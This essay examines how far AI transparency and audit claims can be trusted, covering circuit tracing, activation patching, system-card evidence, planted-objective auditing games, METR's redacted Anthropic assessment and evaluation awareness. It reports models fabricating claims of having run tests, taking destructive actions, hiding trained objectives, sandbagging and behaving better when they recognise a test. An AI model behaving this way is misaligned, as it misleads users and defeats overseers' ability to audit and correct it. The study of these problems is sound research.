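In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours with one of its internal features turned up (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*). The company's researchers had found this feature, a combination of neurons that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the altered model "absurdly fun and weird" and found that the bridge was likely to come up whatever he asked. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was Golden Gate.

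The demonstration showed that amplifying this feature was enough to bring the bridge into unrelated conversations. A good label score could not have shown this, because features from a network with random weights can also score well. Amplifying one of those features would be very unlikely to produce fluent text about a single landmark.

The experiment did not establish that Claude ordinarily uses the feature when someone asks about the bridge. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the feature and see whether Claude's answers about the bridge got worse. The experiment also did not show that the label was complete. A feature for San Francisco landmarks in general might also have made Claude keep mentioning the bridge, since it is the city's most famous landmark.

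Visitors also couldn't tell from the conversations whether Anthropic had changed the network's activations, because a hidden instruction to mention the bridge in every reply would have produced much the same conversations. The pelican's name, for example, was about equally likely either way. The demonstration was a test for the researchers, who could see which activations they had changed, but it was closer to a display for the public, who had to take Anthropic's word for it or read the research paper the company had published the same week.

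### How Claude added 36 and 59

To find out how a model reaches a particular answer, researchers need to know which of its parts to change. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a five-step tracing method to identify those parts, and the Dallas experiment also used this method.

1. Researchers build a substitute for part of the model. They train a set of features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce what the neurons contribute. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features.
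2. They fit the substitute to one prompt. It never matches the original exactly, so they add error terms to make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words that the network draws on at each point, and hold them fixed.
3. They work backwards from the answer and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer itself. The result is a diagram of links, called an attribution graph.
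4. They remove the weak links, and group and label the remaining features by hand.
5. They return to the original model and suppress or swap the groups, to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute model rather than Claude. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis about Claude until an intervention supports it.

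For 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the approximate sum and another for the exact last digit. On the first, features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and from there to a sum near 92. On the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which works like an entry in an addition table, led to a sum ending in 5. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, only 95 fits both results.

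The researchers then asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and afterwards how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers traced the 95 in that conversation too and found the same features as before, which showed the other method.

This was an explanation after the fact, so it doesn't show that written steps are useless when they come before an answer.

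The model's explanation was false, but the trace gives no reason to call it a lie. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process that it has no insight into. Similarly, someone who recognises a friend across the street may sincerely but wrongly say that they recognised the friend's hat. Calling a model's account of itself dishonest therefore requires evidence about what the model had access to, as well as evidence that the account is wrong.

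Some of the best evidence for the addition-table feature comes from text that contains no sums. The feature was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digits are again 9 and 6. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. There would be no reason to expect an 8 if the feature only marked references or the number 95. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that it would end at minute 45, which is 6 + 39.

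### What a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they say prove that certain mechanisms exist but are "undoubtedly a biased sample". They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or had one that the substitute had no feature for.

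Tracing is therefore much better at finding a mechanism than at ruling one out. Suppose that a company traces a suspicious answer and finds no sign of a hidden motive. If tracing would reveal such a motive only a quarter of the time, finding nothing is about as weak as a model's silence about a hint, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3 in favour of innocence. (The researchers' figure is for satisfying insight, not for detecting motives, so this is only a rough guide.)

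A trace can't explain why the network attended to one word and not another, because the method copies the attention patterns and holds them fixed. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked a network for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that similar features accounted for most of the computation in all three languages. But a crucial link, from the idea of an opposite to the idea of largeness, seemed to operate by changing where the network attended, so the graph could not show it.

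The interventions also have a weakness. When the researchers suppress a feature, they hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph, and their agreement doesn't test it. Beyond that layer the predictions can fail, and some of the indirect links in a graph may not exist in the original model. The researchers acknowledge these limits and rely most on changes in what the model writes, which the method doesn't guarantee.

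Outsiders can check the method on a mechanism they already understand, where a wrong trace would be obvious. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

Some interventions also have to be very strong. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, the researchers applied the new features at six times their natural strength, though the change began to work at about four times. A network altered that strongly may be doing something it never does in ordinary use.

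### Switching on a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the problem with a network small enough to work out by hand. It has three internal units and simply copies its input. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

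A researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in some activations from a run on 5, a procedure called activation patching. If she copies unit 3, the output becomes 5, which is correct evidence that unit 3 matters. But she might copy the average of units 1 and 2, which is 0.5 in the run on 1 and 2.5 in the run on 5. To do this, she adds 2 to each unit.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
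| Ordinary run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, unit 3 copied from the run on 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, average of units 1 and 2 copied from the run on 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is 5 again, as it would be if the researcher had found the signal. But unit 2 is now 2, a value it never takes in ordinary use. She has built a new path from a unit that the network doesn't use and a unit that normally does nothing. Poe objected that showing how the Turk's player might move did not show how he did move. The same objection applies here, even though she has made the machine work her way.

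Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off just as John is handing something to someone, the model rates Mary about 33 times as likely as John to be the next word, on average. Earlier research had found that one block of neurons played no significant part in producing this result. Makelov and colleagues still had a computer search that block for a mixture of neurons whose activity, when copied from a sentence with the names in the other order, would push the model towards John. They measured how far the right name's advantage fell, on a logarithmic scale where 100 per cent means the two names became equally likely.

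| What they copied | Fall in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% (the preference grew) |
| The mixture that the search found | 46.7% |
| That mixture, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% |
| Only the part that later layers ignore | 0% |

Copying the whole block didn't help John at all, but copying one mixture from it cut Mary's lead to between six and seven to one. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the mixture that could not influence the output by itself, as expected if the patch worked through a dormant path. Another mixture, found in the main channel that carries information between layers, reversed the model's preference, reducing it by 140.7 per cent, and still reduced it by 127.5 per cent after similar trimming. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject patching, but they conclude that a successful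 patch needs further evidence before anyone can say that it found what the model uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that networks spread information over many units, and that some of the variation in those units will naturally have no effect on later layers. In their view, finding this variation is a discovery about the network.

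They also argue, using the three-unit network, that the trimming check can reject a good explanation. They take unit 3, which carries the signal, remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, and patch in the rest. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, but only because they use the trimmed direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' formula uses a direction of length one, which gives an output of 5. It also gives 5 for the misleading mixture of units 1 and 2, because only one combination of units affects the output in such a small network, and both trimmed directions point along it. The example shows how a dormant path can arise, but not whether the check works. GPT-2 provides better evidence, because the check gave very different results for the two mixtures there.

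Wu and colleagues are more convincing about the size of the effect. The misleading mixture changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a null result. They point out that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50 per cent, though the model's answer would stay the same. They are right that the measure can mislead in this way, but GPT-2 usually prefers one answer by a wide margin. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to the same signal, so three parts with effects of this size could together change the answer.

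Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results, with success rates of 4 per cent in the block of neurons and 70 per cent in the main channel. The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names but disagree about whether the weak result is an illusion or a failed search. In either case, a demonstrator could show an audience a real shift in the model's preferences and point to the wrong part of the model as its normal cause.

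Researchers had found that they could edit a fact in a model by changing layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored, and Makelov and colleagues attribute this to another dormant path. Wu and colleagues object that each search in this experiment used a single pair of facts, so it may have found only a way to force one answer. They recommend searching with many examples and testing on new ones, which is sound advice for any intervention.

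Interventions can also miss a feature's role. Some networks have backup parts that are normally inactive and take over when researchers disable the usual ones. If the output stays the same after researchers remove a feature, the network may still have been relying on it beforehand.

The dormant-path objection is stronger against Golden Gate Claude than against the Dallas experiment, because the Golden Gate Claude evidence came only from amplifying a feature in conversations where that feature would normally be inactive. In the Dallas experiment, suppressing features also removed the expected part of the answer. A path that normally does nothing can't explain that result.

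### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic now uses evidence from inside its models in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. One reason is that a model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test, and its written reasoning may not mention this. Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, among the best models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

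Researchers can test this explanation by suppressing the activations that represent being tested. If the model still behaves well, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes suppressing these activations and repeating its behavioural audits and its tests for deception. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview. Such a result could look better than it should if backup parts of the network take over from the suppressed activations, and a strong intervention could change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the test.

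The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a clear example of internal evidence about a false statement.

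A user asked the model to improve the computer opponent in a browser game. The model wrote two versions and reported in its testing notes that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had not run either version, and it had no tools in that session to run code. The statement was clearly false even without looking inside the model. It was unclear whether the model had lost track of what it had done or was knowingly making the result up.

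Anthropic investigated with a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at a given point in the text into a written description. Where the model wrote about the runs, the descriptions indicated that it had run no simulation in that session and was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

These descriptions are evidence against the model having been honestly confused. If it had confused planning a simulation with running one, descriptions of its activations should have been less likely to mention invention. But they don't show that the model's knowledge that it could not run code helped produce the sentence. The conversation made that fact plain, so the activations might have carried it whether or not it affected what the model wrote. The tool also produces fluent sentences, and a phrase such as "inventing a narrative" may partly be an interpretation added by the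 tool.

Anthropic found the example by having a Claude model with access to the tool search transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Claude looked for places where the internal descriptions differed from what the model in the transcript had written, then grouped the findings for people to review. If such descriptions wrongly mentioned fabrication one time in a hundred, a search through 1,000 of them would turn up about ten striking examples by chance. Several descriptions of the same passage agreed, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they aren't independent because they all come from the same conversation.

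Anthropic is fairly cautious about these results. All the activations came from an early version of the model, not the one it released. Its reviewers rated how much each kind of finding revealed about the model's motives, and concluded that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. Anthropic also warns that a sufficiently clever model could fool its whole assessment. In its behavioural tests, the finished model was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, so the game is not a typical case.

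The same card describes a simulated conversation, spread over many months, with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting that they turn to friends and a therapist. Nothing in the prompts or replies mentioned grading, but the descriptions of the model's activations included "a reward-model scoring example", so it is unclear whether the model would treat a real user equally well. Suppressing those activations and running the conversation again would help answer that.

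To check the browser game finding, Anthropic could apply the tool to sessions in which the model had run a simulation and reported the result. If the tool's descriptions still mentioned invention, they would not be evidence of a lie. If they didn't, researchers could amplify whatever represents "never ran it" in the original session and see whether the model withdrew its claim.

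## Outside audits: a planted secret and a redacted assessment

Anthropic examined its own model in the browser game case and decided what to publish about it. An outside audit is done by people who did not build the system. Their verdict is worth little if they would have missed a fault, and the most direct way to test whether they would catch one is to have them search a model in which someone has planted a fault.

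### A model with a planted aim

Marks and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study from Anthropic. Chatbots usually learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers during training. The researchers wrote fake documents about quirks that reward models supposedly had, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They trained a language model first on these documents and then to exploit some of the quirks. It also began to exploit quirks that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Further training made it unlikely to reveal this aim when asked.

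Four teams of researchers had three days to find the model's hidden aim. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The searches helped a great deal because the training data included the fake documents, so a team that guessed what to look for could find the secret written out.

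If an ordinary audit finds nothing, either the model has no secret or the auditors missed it. Planting a secret rules out the first possibility, so the result measures the audit rather than the model. Airports do the same when they insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether staff notice. Windisch trusted his search of the Turk because he had looked into every corner. If a friend had hidden a child in one of two similar cabinets and let him search both, he would have learned how reliable his searches were.

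Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access matters, since the fourth may have failed for reasons other than its access. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent solved it 13 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

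### Fifty-six more secrets

One model with one secret can't show whether a method works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, once with sample conversations that displayed it and once with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

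The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
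|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| A control that pushed the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped the teams in 2025, made little difference on any kind of target. Some other tools that read or changed activations helped, but mainly on models that had learned their secret from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing.

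Models trained on documents were by far the easiest to audit. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on these models after the weaker training against confessing, and in 82.6 per cent after the stronger. The tool helped only modestly on models trained on sample conversations, and most of that improvement disappeared after the stronger training. Marks and colleagues planted their secret using documents, so the three teams that found it may have had a model that was unusually easy to audit.

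Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up good clues when they tested it separately and still not help the agent. The agent used the tool too seldom, mistook noise for clues, or drew no conclusion from a clue it had. A stronger agent, or people given three days, might make fewer of these mistakes.

These success rates limit what a clean audit can prove. Take a developer who thinks there is one chance in ten that a model has a secret of this kind, and whose auditors find such secrets 58 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability of a secret falls to

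0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 per cent. With the 86.6 per cent rate it would fall to 1.5 per cent. In a real audit nobody knows which rate applies, because that depends on how the model acquired the secret, if it has one.

Assuming no false alarms is also generous. All 56 models had a secret and the agent always made ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise by AISI and others, did include normal models. One team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, or doing worse on tests than they could, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Briefly training the models on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

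### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's audit of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 tried to find out how fast the company was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. There was no planted answer to check the findings against. The audit also examined the company rather than a model's inner mechanism, so METR could have got every figure right without learning why Claude gives any particular answer.

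METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them figures on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR took no payment apart from free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

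METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

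The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

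METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which the company's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result, so personal speed is a poor measure of how fast the models improve.

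### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had stated publicly in its August risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that Anthropic believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

METR had read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

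The number two mattered because it was a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

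The August sentence was probably true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how close the company was. Maelzel's remark about disclosing the mechanism was similarly accurate but incomplete. Readers of the public report could not have discovered the problem with the August sentence, but METR could because it had both versions. For this finding, METR published enough for others to follow the argument.

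### What Anthropic removed, and why

Other findings are much harder to follow because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow the research. METR said it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

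Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could make the danger worse, and publication can't be undone. The same details are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic's competitors. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in a letter of 4 December to the chair of a House of Commons committee. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions protect the public and how many protect only the business.

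The public benchmark analysis is consistent with any value from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff settled on about two partly because of evidence they cannot show, so a reader who wants to be that confident has to trust them. METR wrote that this reliance was "much more than would be ideal". White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

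There are some reasons to trust METR. It said where the gaps were and criticised Anthropic's August wording. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected that a staff survey was too small and too vaguely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. An auditor that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have published that finding.

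White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions, but the company may have had a reason to accept a worrying finding about itself even if it was false. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors tend to like fast progress.

METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether they let it in again. Halfway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. It is useful for readers to know this, but they can't tell what the check would have found. METR had written in a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's reports that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

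Heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. But that report was about whether agents might slip out of control, which a company can discuss without revealing how it trains its models, while questions about the speed of research directly involve trade secrets.

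In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. She works at METR but was expressing her own views. She thinks it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. The August report illustrates her point. If Anthropic had been required to publish its central estimate and a range, METR could have checked those figures instead of interpreting a phrase.

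Anthropic could show the evidence to a few more people without publishing it in full. The committee's chair had asked about the redactions, and White replied that the company could not provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full version. A second evaluator with the same access would also help. If it worked separately and reached a figure similar to METR's, readers would have independent evidence for METR's finding without competitors learning anything.

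### Whether the audited system is the one in use

Even a thorough audit fails if it examines a different system from the one in use. The Turk's hidden player swung the partitions aside after the doors were shut, so spectators never saw the cabinet as it was arranged during play. X let people run a small model at home but ranked the live feed with a different one.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, came second on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it disclosed in a note in its announcement. The version that people could download was different, and it came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

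Anyone who has the original weights can check for a substitution by comparing answers. Suppose an auditor asks a model to name an animal, 100 times on her own computer and 100 times through a company's online service. Her copy names a cat 60 times and the service 40 times. If the same model were behind both, a gap of 20 or more would arise by chance only about once in 200 attempts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a more powerful version of this test that compares whole answers to many prompts. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights.

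The 11 companies weren't necessarily cheating, since a service may compress a model to save money or use different settings, and either can change its answers. But a safety audit of Meta's weights would not have described exactly what those customers were using.

The comparison needs a trusted copy of the original, which outsiders don't have for models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) also found that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting a close substitute, such as a lightly compressed copy, and pointed to secure hardware as a stronger solution. An auditor computes a short fingerprint of the weights she has examined, and a protected chip in the company's data centre reports the fingerprint of the weights it is running. If the two match, the weights are the same, and she doesn't need to compare the models' text. The fingerprint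 would also have to cover the instructions and filters around the model, because these can change its behaviour without changing the weights.

In the Anthropic assessment, substitution would have meant supplying false or selectively chosen records. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on benchmark scores from the company. There is no sign of crude falsification, which would have been unlikely to succeed because METR could compare the scores with other internal data and question the people who worked with them.

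### Whether a model behaves the same outside the test

An auditor may have the right model and still see behaviour that occurs only during the audit. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one record of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

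In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also wrote more often that somebody was probably testing it. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to strengthen this idea, the model took fewer covert actions, and when they removed the idea, it took more. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, though the experiment can't show how much.

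The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The effects Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 5 were modest. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was low. But it was concerned that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the evidence for its good behaviour, and that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected.

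Running more tests of the same kind does little to solve this, because tests from one laboratory tend to look alike. Suppose a model misbehaves in ordinary use, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. If the tests were independent, a hundred of them would almost certainly catch it. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so a hundred good results may be worth little more than one.

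METR has tried to find out how models view its tests by reading their reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an AI reviewer searched the written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't, and that the review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also filled in a checklist, and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reading the reasoning has since become less reliable because newer models can do more without writing it down, and the checklist was never independent because it relies on OpenAI's word.

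Auditors can avoid some of the difficulty by examining work a model did for real users before anyone planned an audit. They should choose the records themselves, because the company could otherwise leave out the bad ones. Somebody also has to protect the users' privacy. These records are least useful for finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 sessions will miss it about nine times in ten.

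## How far the Turk is a good model for AI transparency claims

An auditor who picks a company's records herself has more control over what she sees than Maelzel's audiences had, but many other AI demonstrations are closer to Maelzel's. The Turk is a good model for how people watching these demonstrations mistakenly assume that the parts on view account for the machine's behaviour. It is a poor model for AI developers, who often don't know why their models behave as they do, whereas Maelzel knew exactly what was in his cabinet.

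### The cases side by side

| Case | What the audience saw | Who chose it | At rest or running | Explanation excluded | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Turk's doors | Brass wheels, and cupboards with no man in view | Maelzel | At rest | A full-sized player who kept still | A player who moved |
| The Turk's magnets | Play continuing beside a loadstone | Spectators, within limits | Running | Magnetic control from outside | A hidden player |
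| XPeng's IRON | Metal inside one leg | XPeng | Running | An ordinary performer in a suit | A remote operator or recorded movements |
| X's ranking code | Code and, at times, scoring weights | X | At rest | Some false beliefs about the formula, such as that subscribers got no boost | A live model that favours particular posts |
| Written reasoning | Text produced before an answer | The developer, who may show only a summary | A record of one run | Unwritten planning, on tasks too hard to do without writing | An influence that the text omits |
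| Heat maps and feature labels | Pictures and short descriptions | Researchers | Records of runs | A picture that ignores the weights, if researchers compare it with a randomised network's | A feature that the network doesn't use |
| Swapping Texas for California | "Sacramento" in place of "Austin" | Anthropic's researchers | Running, with a part changed | Texas features that have no effect | A shortcut operating alongside them |
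| Audits with a planted secret | Whether auditors find a known fault | The researchers who planted it | Running | Auditors who can't find that kind of fault | A fault that a model acquired in another way |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Company records, heavily redacted for the public | METR asked, and Anthropic could refuse or redact | Records of past work | Progress no faster than before | For outsiders, any pace from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one |

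Showing a machine while it runs is not enough. The magnet tests took place while the Turk was playing, yet spectators learned almost nothing from them about a hidden player.

A demonstration can provide some evidence even when the exhibitor controls it, as with Anthropic's swap of Texas for California. The exhibitor's control matters less when the demonstration tests a prediction that could easily have failed, though readers still can't tell from it how many other predictions failed and went unpublished.

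In the physical cases, the explanation that the demonstration didn't rule out involved a place the audience wasn't looking at, such as the other cupboard or a room off stage. Once a company has published a network's weights, no part of the network is hidden. People can still explain the same numbers in different ways, and showing them more of the network doesn't help them choose between those explanations.

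### Three kinds of transparency

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Creel (2020), distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help describe what each audience was missing. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows, meaning the general rules that turn its input into output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion when the program ran, including the hardware and data involved.

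Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, found coding errors by running the same model through two standard software packages. They had known what the packages were supposed to calculate, but not that the code did it wrongly. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could find that fault by reading the program.

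X's August release gave readers much functional and structural knowledge about its scoring formula, but no record of the predictions that put a particular post at the top of somebody's feed. With an open-weight network, by contrast, people can trace any run but may not know what rule the network has learned. The Turk's audiences most needed run transparency, since they never saw the inside of the cabinet during play.

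Creel also defends some explanations that don't show the real mechanism. A method called LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simple formula to a system's answers in similar cases. A doctor might learn from it that a diagnosis of flu depended on sneezing and a headache without fatigue. Creel acknowledges that the diagnostic system never used that formula, but the formula describes how the system's answers change in cases close to that one. This is a good argument against concluding from the Turk that an explanation is worthless unless it reveals the actual machinery, but it depends on somebody checking the formula's predictions against the system.

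Creel deliberately leaves out cases where a company hides information or an audience can't understand it. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) address the second case in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*. They adopt a distinction between nominal transparency, which only makes information available, and effective transparency, which requires people who can understand and use it. Published weights give nearly everyone only nominal transparency.

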